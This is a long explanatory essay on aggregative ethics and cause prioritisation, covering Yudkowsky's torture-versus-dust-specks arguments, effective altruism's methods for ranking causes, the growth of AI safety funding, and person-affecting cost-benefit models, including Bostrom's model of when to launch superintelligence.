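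Yudkowsky also appeals to mathematical proofs that a person with inconsistent preferences about uncertain outcomes can end up accepting a set of bets that is sure to lose. Such proofs can support maximising the expected value of some quantity, but they don't show that this quantity grows in proportion to the number of lives. Yudkowsky's list of possible meanings of "utilitarianism" has separate entries for weighting harms by their probability and for treating two independent harms as exactly twice as bad as one, and he accepts both.

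### Torture and dust specks

In *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (October 2007), Yudkowsky tested how far his readers would go in adding up small harms across people. He asked whether they would prefer that one person be tortured for fifty years or that 3^^^3 people each get a speck of dust in the eye. The speck irritates for a fraction of a second and has no further effects, such as causing a car crash.

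The number 3^^^3 is a tower of powers, with 3 raised to the power of 3 again and again. A tower of two threes equals 27, a tower of three equals 7,625,597,484,987, and a tower of four is already far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. The full tower contains 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Yudkowsky chose a number so large that nobody would need to work out exactly how bad a speck is.

Yudkowsky called the answer obvious without saying what it was. Most readers who replied chose the specks, and many were indignant that anyone could choose otherwise. He thinks the specks are worse.

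A later LessWrong post, *How bad is the torture option?*, estimates how many dust specks would be as bad as fifty years of torture. It assumes that a brain has ten perceptions a second and that discomfort has twenty levels. The lowest is no discomfort, the next is a speck and the highest is torture. From the speck upwards, each level is twice as bad as the one before, so a moment of torture is 2¹⁸, or 262,144, times as bad as a speck. Fifty years contain about 16 billion such moments. (The post gives 2¹⁹ and 1.5 billion, apparently through arithmetic errors.) The torture is therefore as bad as about four quadrillion specks, or one for each person on half a million Earths. This is far smaller than 3^^^3. But the twenty levels are a guess, and the calculation assumes that torture and specks belong on the same scale, which many readers denied.

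### The argument by small steps

In *Circular Altruism* (January 2008), Yudkowsky tried to persuade these readers without assuming any such scale. He first asked them to compare torturing one person for fifty years with torturing a googol people (10¹⁰⁰) for one second less than fifty years. He assumed everyone would prefer that the one person be tortured. He then compared a googol people suffering for slightly less than fifty years with a googol times as many suffering for a tiny bit less than that, and the larger group's suffering again seems worse. He kept reducing the suffering very slightly and multiplying the number of victims by a googol, until he was comparing two dust specks each for some people with one speck each for a googol times as many.

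The final number is a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. It leaves room for 10⁹⁸ multiplications by a googol, so each reduction in suffering can be extremely small. The argument has three premises:

- However many people suffer some pain, it would be worse for a googol times as many people to suffer a very slightly milder one.
- A finite series of such slight reductions leads from fifty years of torture to a dust speck.
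- If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

Together, the steps imply that enough specks are worse than the torture. A person who accepts every step but still prefers the specks to the torture has circular preferences. Yudkowsky compares her to a driver who keeps going from San Jose to San Francisco to Oakland and back to San Jose, and who may enjoy the trip but isn't getting anywhere.

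The argument rules out the view that specks can never outweigh torture, but it doesn't prove that total harm is strictly proportional to the number of victims. It would still work if two people's pain were somewhat less than twice as bad as one person's, as long as multiplying the victims by a googol always outweighed a slight reduction in the pain. To prove strict proportionality, Yudkowsky still needs the premise that each person's harm counts the same regardless of how many others are suffering.

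### Ways to resist the conclusion

Some readers said that a dust speck isn't a harm at all, so no number of specks adds up to one. They were denying that the series of reductions ends in anything bad. In his revised essay, Yudkowsky replaces the speck with a hiccup and the torture with a shark attack, and argues that if a hiccup is even slightly bad, some number of hiccups must be worse than the attack. The argument can use a stubbed toe instead for readers who also consider a hiccup trivial.

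Others accepted that a speck is slightly bad but thought the total badness of many specks approaches a limit. If that limit is 10 units and the badness of the torture is 10,000, no number of specks can equal the torture. Anyone who holds this view must give up the premise that each person's harm counts the same. The speck in the millionth person's eye must matter less than the one in the first person's, even if neither knows the other exists.

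The bounded view also conflicts with the first premise of the small steps. One reader pointed out that the limit for 49 years of torture must be much higher than 10,000, or it would be better to torture a trillion people for 49 years than one person for 50. As the pain becomes milder, the limit must fall below 10,000 at some point. On this view, once enough people suffer a given pain, the total is so close to its limit that no number of people suffering a slightly milder pain can exceed that total, even if the milder pain is only a second shorter.

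One defence of a limit is that a human brain can have only finitely many different experiences. Among 3^^^3 people, most would be exact duplicates of someone else from birth to death, and perhaps a duplicate experience adds nothing. But the number of different experiences might still be large enough for the specks to outweigh the torture.

Many people object that torture is bad in a different way from specks, because it can break a mind, and that no quantity of one can equal any quantity of the other. They have to reject the first premise at whichever step crosses from the serious kind of harm to the trivial kind. If the line falls at unbearable pain, it is worse for one person to suffer just above that line for a year than for a trillion people to suffer just below it for a trillion years.

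Yudkowsky adds that if serious harms had absolute priority, trivial ones would never affect a decision, because every choice has some tiny chance of leading to a serious harm. People don't live that way, since they don't call a doctor about every sneeze, even though it could be the first sign of something fatal. His argument works only if tiny probabilities count, so someone who ignores risks below a certain probability can give serious harms absolute priority and still take trivial ones into account.

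Critics of utilitarianism still often cite the case. Émile Torres, Gebru's co-author on TESCREAL, has written that most philosophers would vehemently object to Yudkowsky's conclusion. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends that conclusion in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* and calls Torres's account "extremely misleading". A commenter on the post argues that suffering exists only in someone's mind, so a trillion specks in a trillion eyes never combine into a larger pain. This denies that harms to different people add up at all, an idea that contractualist philosophers have developed much further. Yudkowsky would probably answer with the example of the children on the railway line, where two deaths seem worse than one even though nobody suffers both.

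All these replies are about which outcome is worse. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion of *Circular Altruism* objected to the question itself, arguing that morality is fundamentally about "things that you just don't do to other people". Someone who thinks this way could agree that the specks are worse and still refuse to torture anyone to prevent them. They can accept all three premises and reject only the further assumption that people should always bring about the better outcome.

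### From scope insensitivity to extinction

Yudkowsky applied the psychology of scope insensitivity to human extinction in his 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The 1918 influenza killed 25 to 50 million people and the Second World War about 60 million. He writes that if the expected deaths from some danger rise from 10 million to 100 million, people see one more zero on the page but don't become ten times as determined to prevent it.

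Yudkowsky also writes that figures such as 500 million deaths, and above all the extinction of humanity, seem to "trigger a different mode of thinking". People who would never hurt a child hear about a threat to the species and say that perhaps it doesn't deserve to survive. They would be outraged by a proposal to destroy Paris, yet they discuss the end of humanity calmly. He attributes this to people judging descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Human extinction includes the death of everyone the reader loves, but the phrase sounds like something from a novel or a philosophy book.

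Yudkowsky admits that this is only his own observation. Psychologists had not yet run experiments on how people think about existential risk, and he thought they should. His claim also goes beyond what the surveys found. The people in the bird study cared roughly as much about 200,000 birds as about 2,000, while the people Yudkowsky describes seem to stop caring once the number includes everyone.

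Scope insensitivity is one of the chapter's explanations for the lack of action against existential risks. Another is that people look to one another to decide whether there is an emergency. In an experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke entered a room, and 75% of people who were alone reported it. When two other people were present and deliberately ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

The chapter ends with the stakes of the astronomical argument, which extend beyond the six billion people then alive to all the stars that humanity's descendants may reach. Yudkowsky says he can't feel a future of that size. The argument about scope doesn't require stakes this large. The surveys were about creatures that already exist or will exist anyway, and *One Life Against the World* explicitly leaves aside the value of future generations. Someone can correct their feelings about eight billion deaths by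 multiplying and still think that people who will never exist lose nothing.

### Yudkowsky's limits on the rule

Yudkowsky warns his readers against using this psychology to win arguments. He writes that anyone who knows enough biases can find one behind every opinion they dislike, and so avoid ever changing their mind. A critic should first show that the other person has the facts wrong. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause extinction may take full account of the number of lives at stake and disagree only about the probability, which experiments on scope insensitivity cannot settle. By 2008 Yudkowsky considered one of his own earlier probability estimates "complete gibberish". He had put a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018.

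Yudkowsky also doesn't apply the rule to everything. He values music for more than the pleasure it produces, and would rather a person composed it than an unconscious machine, so that somebody has the joy of composing. He thinks the value of a single event can be arbitrarily complicated. He multiplies when there are many such events or when they are uncertain, and insists on it most when lives are at stake. Even then, he rejects arguments that rest on a minuscule probability of a vast outcome, a problem he named "Pascal's mugging".

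His most important limit is on harmful means. He understands why people want some rules to have no exceptions, since a government with any legal excuse for torture will make the most of it. Later in 2008, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he argued that evolution has made people prone to believe sincerely that whatever gives them power is good for everyone. Someone who concludes that a harmful act would serve the greater good should therefore suspect the reasoning and keep to the rule against the act. This gives a strict utilitarian a reason not to lie or steal for the sake of billions of future people, because human judgement is weak, while still valuing those people just as much.

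## Effective altruism's method for ranking causes

Yudkowsky told his readers to multiply, but a donor with $1,000 or a student choosing a career also needs numbers to multiply. Effective altruists spent years working out how to get those numbers. They began with charities that save children from malaria, and by 2016 their method ranked AI risk first among causes.

### From a drowning child to the cost of a life

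The moral starting point was an essay the philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued from the principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a death.

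The principle applies regardless of distance, so a refugee in Bengal has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. It also applies regardless of how many other people could help. Singer argued that £5 from each person would be enough for the refugees only if everyone gave it. Not everyone does, so a sixth pound still prevents suffering, and people are obliged to give more than £5. He concluded that giving is a duty rather than a kindness, and that it is wrong to spend money on fashionable clothes while people starve.

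Singer's principle is weaker than full utilitarianism. It only requires people to prevent bad things, and it can excuse them if doing so would involve something "wrong in itself". It also doesn't specify which charity to support.

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to answer that question by estimating what each charity achieves per dollar. Charities' own figures were little help. GiveWell (2017) cites a campaign that told donors a $10 bednet saves a life, although most children who get a net would have survived without one. The economist Jeffrey Sachs estimated that 100 nets save one child a year. At $10 a net, that is $200 per life if the nets last five years, and this figure holds only if families use every net they receive. Using 2021 figures, GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for $3,500 to $5,500, including delivery, management and other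 costs.

GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) estimates that malaria medicine in Nigeria saves about one life for every $3,000. A month's treatment costs $1.37 and the average child receives 4.4 of these treatments in a season, so treating a child costs about $6 and $3,000 pays for about 500 children. Around 70% of child malaria deaths happen in the high-transmission season, and the medicine prevents an estimated 46% of those deaths, or about a third of the year's total. GiveWell reaches its estimate by combining this with the local death rate and allowing for what other funders would have done anyway.

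Besides this number, GiveWell considers a charity's track record and the strength of the evidence, because some of the inputs are guesses and others are value judgements, such as how much extra income is as good as preventing a death. Karnofsky argued in 2011 against taking such estimates literally. To compare different kinds of benefit, GiveWell measures programmes against giving cash to very poor people, and may fund only those it estimates do at least ten times as much good per dollar.

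### From charities to causes

In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd describes how he came to found the careers organisation 80,000 Hours with MacAskill. Toby Ord had shown him data on health treatments, where the most cost-effective treatment did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. Errors in the original analysis had exaggerated the best result, but the best treatments were still far ahead after the correction. Todd reasoned that if treatments within one field differed this much, whole fields might differ even more, so choosing the wrong field could reduce the good a person did by more than choosing the wrong charity.

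Randomised trials can compare treatments for disease, but nobody can run a trial of whether research prevents an AI catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* acknowledges that ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is extremely hard for political advocacy, for original research and for fields where nobody yet knows what works. Its alternative, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy first devised, divides the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

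- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- Solvability, which others call tractability, is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources devoted to it.
- Neglectedness depends on how few resources the problem already gets. An extra dollar is a larger proportional increase when current spending is low.

Written as fractions, the factors multiply to give the quantity a donor wants to know:

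(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The share of the problem solved and the proportional increase in resources each appear once above and once below the line, so they cancel.

80,000 Hours scores solvability by its expected value. Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of spending produces the same amount of progress. This means an extra dollar does a tenth as much good when spending is ten times higher.

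Because problems differ by factors of thousands, 80,000 Hours scores each criterion on a logarithmic scale, where a two-point difference means a tenfold difference. Users can then add the scores instead of multiplying the quantities.

### AI risk compared with a well-funded disease

In an early profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at 1% to 10%. He estimated current funding at $10 million a year, and thought that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about a hundredth of its size. An imaginary disease that already receives $10 billion a year can serve as a comparison. Curing it would save 100 million years of healthy life annually, the value 80,000 Hours gives to curing cancer, and doubling the spending would also solve a hundredth of the problem.

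| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 15 | 8 | 4 | 27 |
| Well-funded disease | 12 | 2 | 4 | 18 |

The nine-point gap means an extra dollar does about 30,000 times as much good against AI risk as against the disease. Neglectedness contributes six of the nine points, a factor of 1,000, because a thousand times as much money already goes to the disease. Scale contributes the other three, a factor of about 30.

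Scale matters so little here because 80,000 Hours' scoring table equates a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk with a billion years of healthy life each year, or ten cures for cancer. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs "extremely uncertain" and says they reflect its own judgement.

A total utilitarian who uses Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10²⁴ future lives would reject this exchange rate, because one percentage point of extinction risk would be worth 10²² lives. In the scoring table, 100 healthy years equal about three lives, so a billion healthy years a year comes to roughly 3 billion lives over a century. The percentage point is worth about three trillion times its value in the table, which raises the scale score for AI risk from 15 to 40.

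With a scale score of 40, neglectedness and solvability hardly matter. Suppose AI safety already received $100 billion a year and doubling that would remove only one ten-thousandth of the risk. It would score zero on both factors and still beat the disease by 22 points. It would still rank higher if the disease had almost no funding and doubling that funding would cure it completely, because the disease could then score at most 32. With 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety's scale score would be about 20, enough to beat the well-funded disease but not a badly neglected one.

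The method therefore compares causes on all three factors only if something caps the scale score. An exchange rate like 80,000 Hours' can cap it, as can counting only the eight billion people now alive.

80,000 Hours also discounts its results. Some of its scores imply that working on one problem is 10,000 times more effective than working on another, and it doesn't believe the real differences are that large. A very high score may contain a mistake, and the future is so unpredictable that work on an apparently minor problem could prove useful in unexpected ways. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another only when their scores differ by four points or more.

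The moral premise affects judgments of both scale and neglect. 80,000 Hours judges scale mainly by a problem's significance for future generations, and it expects society to neglect future generations because most people undervalue them. People who share its values will therefore see AI risk as a larger and more unfairly neglected problem than other people do. 80,000 Hours tells readers with other values to substitute their own definition of scale.

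### The decisions of 2016

80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, published in April 2016, introduced the organization's profile of AI risk and estimated total funding for AI safety research at well under $10 million a year. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours ranked ten areas that year, with AI risk first and health in the developing world last, and rated the first over a thousand times more promising than the last.

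Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple provided most of its money. It began supporting AI safety in 2015. In 2016 it announced that AI risk would be a major priority and would get more senior staff time than any other area, and it gave reasons under each of its three criteria. According to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017.

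In assessing importance, Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI" would arrive within 20 years. The term means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy expected the effects to be mostly good, but thought that authoritarians or terrorists might misuse the technology, and that a highly capable system might cause a global catastrophe by pursuing a badly specified goal. It thought such an accident fairly unlikely, but considered the risk important because the stakes were high and it made decisions by expected value. Unlike Bostrom, it did not multiply by an estimate of future lives.

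On neglectedness, it found that only a few organisations were working to reduce the risk. Most were connected to effective altruism, and experienced machine-learning researchers had little involvement. Elon Musk had paid for most of an earlier grants programme but was by then concentrating on OpenAI, a non-profit at the time.

Open Philanthropy's main reservation about AI safety had long been that the problem might not be tractable. Transformative AI could be more than a century away, and work done in 2016 might turn out to be irrelevant. Open Philanthropy changed its mind partly because it now took seriously the possibility that transformative AI would arrive sooner, and partly because researchers had described technical problems that people could already study, like those *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out that year. It also thought steady funding would help the field grow, which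 would be useful even if the early research led nowhere.

Open Philanthropy ranked other harms from AI lower by the same criteria. Automation might put many people out of work and worsen inequality, but Open Philanthropy expected this to happen gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. It was also interested in surveillance, but thought most of the cause's importance lay in transformative AI.

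Open Philanthropy acknowledged possible problems with the decision. Its staff and advisers might be in an echo chamber, publicity about the risk might lead to premature regulation, and catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy to prevent. To test its views, it asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and spoke to 25 of them. It met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, although a few prominent researchers it suspected were sceptical declined to talk.

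### From millions to hundreds of millions

Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety grew slowly at first. It was spending less than $30 million a year in 2020 and, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, about $46 million in 2023. That probably still made it the world's largest funder of AI safety, since the fall of FTX had removed another major source of money.

In 2025 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the transition to advanced AI go well. It still lists other problems, including factory farming and global health, but AI now dominates its work. Its website article *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) introduces AI by comparing it with the plough and the steam engine.

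On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, mainly because it wanted to advise donors beyond Tuna and Moskovitz, whom it had helped give away over $4 billion. Coefficient Giving (2025) still chooses causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Within a cause such as lead poisoning, where researchers can measure lead in blood, it also estimates the cost-effectiveness of individual grants. It finds such estimates less informative for catastrophic risks, where it relies on intermediate goals and compares grants by judgement.

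Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated on 1 November 2026, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at $409 million, based on two of its funds. Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field. It is allocating $1 billion in 2026 to catastrophic risks of all kinds, including those unrelated to AI. In July 2026 it announced a single AI safety grant of $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, over sixteen times what the entire field received each year when 80,000 Hours launched its profile.

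Manifund's 2025 figures for all funders add up to about $570 million, roughly 70% of it from Coefficient Giving. The figures are often best guesses, and they count some money twice when one funder gives through another. Giving by other donors is growing quickly. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million in 2026, although by November the foundation had not published a list of its grants.

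Funding for global health has grown too. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) announced an increase in annual support to $175 million, from an average of $100 million. GiveWell directed $427 million from all its donors to health and poverty programmes in 2025. Donors who took the 2016 scores at face value would have moved this money to AI safety until an extra dollar there did no more good than one spent on malaria.

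### The case for numbers, and doubts within the movement

When Tuna began giving, advisers often told her to follow her passions. She told the Associated Press that if every major donor did this, philanthropy would miss some of the best opportunities to help, "especially the most disadvantaged people". Todd illustrates the effects of such favouritism with the fact that only 5% of American charitable donations go to international issues, although the world's poorest people are far poorer than poor Americans. In another of Todd's examples, a sanctuary for retired donkeys is among Britain's best-funded animal charities, while the worldwide campaign against factory farming receives about $400 million a year to oppose an industry that Todd says kills around a trillion animals.

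Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. In 2011 GiveWell checked a published estimate of a health programme's cost-effectiveness and found errors that had distorted it by a factor of about 100. If the original researchers had only called the programme a very good investment, nobody could have found the errors. Likewise, someone who disagrees with Wiblin about AI risk can say whether he overestimated the probability of catastrophe or the progress that more money would bring, and then work out how much the difference matters.

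Effective altruists often criticise quantification for favouring whatever is easy to count. GiveWell's main model includes only direct or easily measured benefits, with rough percentage adjustments for the rest. The three-factor method can include causes that lack data, but it does so by using guesses instead. In a table, the solvability score of 4 for AI risk looks as reliable as a score based on hospital records, yet if the true figure were a hundred times lower, the total would drop from 27 to 23. 80,000 Hours itself warns that an incomplete model can mislead people who would have done better to use common sense.

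The result also depends on how people define a problem. "Combating malaria" scores better than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. Anyone who wants a cause to do well can therefore define it narrowly. A high score for a whole cause also doesn't show that a particular project within it is good. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a post on the EA Forum, repeats a warning that the framework is only a heuristic and that outstanding opportunities may exist in causes that rank badly.

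Neglectedness is the factor that changes fastest, partly because effective altruists act on it. If annual spending on AI safety rises from $10 million to $1 billion, its neglectedness score falls from 8 to 4, and an extra dollar does a hundredth as much good, assuming logarithmic returns. In the comparison above, AI risk would still score five points higher than the disease, a factor of about 300. The 2016 ranking put AI risk over a thousand times above health in general. Todd now thinks that working on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as effective as working on one of the best global health programmes. One of his reasons is that AI risk receives less than 1% as much investment as global health, which would alone produce the factor of 100 if the two problems were equally large and solvable.

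Safety spending by AI companies complicates this further, because 80,000 Hours counts only the effort that people deliberately direct at a problem. It tries to account for other effort in the solvability score, reasoning that extra money achieves less where companies have already tried the promising approaches. In 2016 Open Philanthropy worried that AI laboratories might eventually do all the relevant work themselves and make its grants unnecessary.

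Todd responds to the new money by looking for problems as neglected now as AI safety was in 2015, such as how people should treat digital minds. He estimates that, within AI risk, about 1,000 people research how to align and control AI systems, while only tens work directly on preventing someone from using AI to seize power.

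## The case that rests on people alive today

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016 without multiplying by an estimate of future lives. Many people in AI safety think no such estimate is needed. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone now alive, and they consider that reason enough to put preventing it first, even if people who might never exist count for nothing.

### Forty years each

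In his paper on the value at stake in the future, Bostrom (2003) asked what a utilitarian should do if she holds a person-affecting view. Sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this loss made extinction comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it should be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". Where she should direct her efforts would depend on detailed calculations of where they would do the most good.

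### The cost of saving a living person

Greaves and MacAskill assumed that spending $1 billion would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1% of its original level. The calculation here, which is not theirs, applies that assumption to only the eight billion people now alive. If the risk is 0.1%, spending $1 billion lowers it by one in 100,000 and saves an expected 80,000 lives.

| Risk of AI catastrophe | Living people saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
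|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| About 0.3% | 250,000 | $4,000 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 5% | 4 million | $250 |

Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so spending on AI safety does as much good per dollar if the risk of catastrophe is about 0.3%, and 16 times as much if the risk is 5%. The result depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much of that risk money can remove, because a vast future can't make up for low values of either when only people alive today count.

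The second of these is little more than a guess. If $1 billion averted only 0.1% of catastrophes, every cost in the table would be ten times higher, and the risk of catastrophe would have to be about 3% for AI safety to match bednets. The comparison also treats all deaths alike, although bednets mostly save young children, who have more than 40 years ahead of them. If a child saved from malaria lives another 60 years, the break-even risk rises to nearly 0.5%. If the catastrophe is decades away, many people now alive will have died of something else. People born in the meantime can replace them in the calculation only if the view also counts everyone who will exist anyway.

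The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that longtermism makes little practical difference to work on existential risk. According to *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a post on the EA Forum, he and the journalist Matthew Yglesias think the near-term risk is high enough for most people to want to prevent it for their own sake and their children's. The forecaster Eli Lifland replied that, if we don't count future generations, reducing existential risk isn't much more effective than the best work on present problems. Someone who wants to prioritize reducing existential risk may therefore need longtermism.

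The table partly supports both. A 5% chance of dying with everyone you know is alarming whatever bednets cost, which is enough for Alexander's point. But a donor has to choose between causes, and a 16-fold advantage is small compared with the possible error in the assumption that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes. If that assumption is ten times too optimistic, the two causes are nearly equal.

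*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* replies to Lifland that the main difference between counting future lives and counting only people alive today is how small a reduction in risk is worth buying. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, spending the entire GDP of the United States to lower the risk by one part in 200 trillion would do as much good as spending it on bednets. If only living people count, the same sum would have to lower the risk by more than 60 percentage points. The person-affecting view can therefore support the best AI safety projects without supporting every project that might help.

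### What governments already pay to save a life

Shulman and Thornley compare the cost of preventing catastrophes with what the American government already spends to protect its citizens. This standard is much easier to meet than the one set by bednets, because the government will pay millions of dollars to save one life.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the coming century, they use Toby Ord's estimates of a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

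Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring waste water for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then work out what that is worth to Americans:

- The catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
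- The lowest value that the Department of Transportation puts on saving a life is $7 million, which makes the total $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate in the official guidance, reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs.

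Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

However, at most $10 billion of the spending is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. The calculation therefore supports the package as a whole rather than the AI spending in particular. Valued in the same way, the benefits of the AI spending would match its cost if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

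A donor who can give anywhere in the world might still prefer bednets. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. Even a reduction of 0.5 points costs $16,000 per life, four times as much as bednets. So governments can have good reason to pay for the package even when an effective altruist could save more lives by funding bednets.

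Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one guided by longtermism. Both governments would fund the most effective measures, because these also save many living people, and any further measures would then reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the chance that it starts to spread, and early detection might halve the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

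Refuges are an exception, because a bunker from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation does almost nothing for the billions of people outside it. Shulman and Thornley think governments should build refuges only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for humanity's future. An average of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

### If nearly everyone would die

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure that supports it and on research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they believe superintelligence would almost certainly mean doom.

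If building advanced AI is almost certain to kill everyone alive, the case against it needs only a very modest moral premise, because nearly every ethical theory condemns such an act. A person can reach that conclusion without adding up possible lives or thinking that numbers matter more than rights. The disagreement is then mainly about the facts. Someone who puts the risk at 5% has to consider what people alive today would lose under a ban.

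### Why living people might want AI sooner

Bostrom thinks a long ban on superintelligence would be very bad for people alive today. He writes that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

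He had already seen this possibility in 2003. If there was even a 1% chance that people then alive would survive to enjoy enormously long and rich lives, the expected benefit to them might be astronomical. But they would have to live long enough to receive it, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people will die of old age first.

The 2026 paper turns this into a model. People have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, a launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if:

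(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

By Bostrom's calculation, developing superintelligence would increase the expected years of life of people alive today if the risk of extinction were below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. These are break-even points, and Bostrom doesn't suggest that people should accept such risks when they could wait for better odds.

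He therefore lets them delay the launch. Each year of delay exposes people to a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but it gives researchers time to make the launch safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. The first year lowers the risk by five percentage points, which more than makes up for the deaths in the meantime. After 9.4 years the risk has fallen to about 19%, and another year would remove just under two points, too little to make up for the people who would die waiting.

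In general, if *p* is the initial risk, *r* the rate at which it declines, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table below shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
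|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom argued that, for a total utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years. In the new model, when the risk is low, the same reduction is worth a delay of about five months to people alive now.

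However, the model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, or 200 million out of eight billion. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8%, because most people now alive are far from old age. At that lower rate, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of nearly a year and a half. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the best time to launch under the same formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, rather than 19%. The correction matters less for longer delays, since the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

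The results also depend on how much people value distant years of their own lives. In the basic model, if safety work makes no progress, launching immediately is best even at a 95% risk. But if people discount later years by 3% annually, never launching is best at a 50% risk. Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research goes fastest once researchers have a finished system to study. In that version, it is often best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

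Safety research is no less valuable on this view. If the initial risk is 50%, raising the annual reduction in risk from 10% to 50% shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 3.9 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 3%. Someone who cares only about living people can therefore want much more spending on safety and still oppose a long pause. But the companies or governments that decide when to launch may have interests of their own. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

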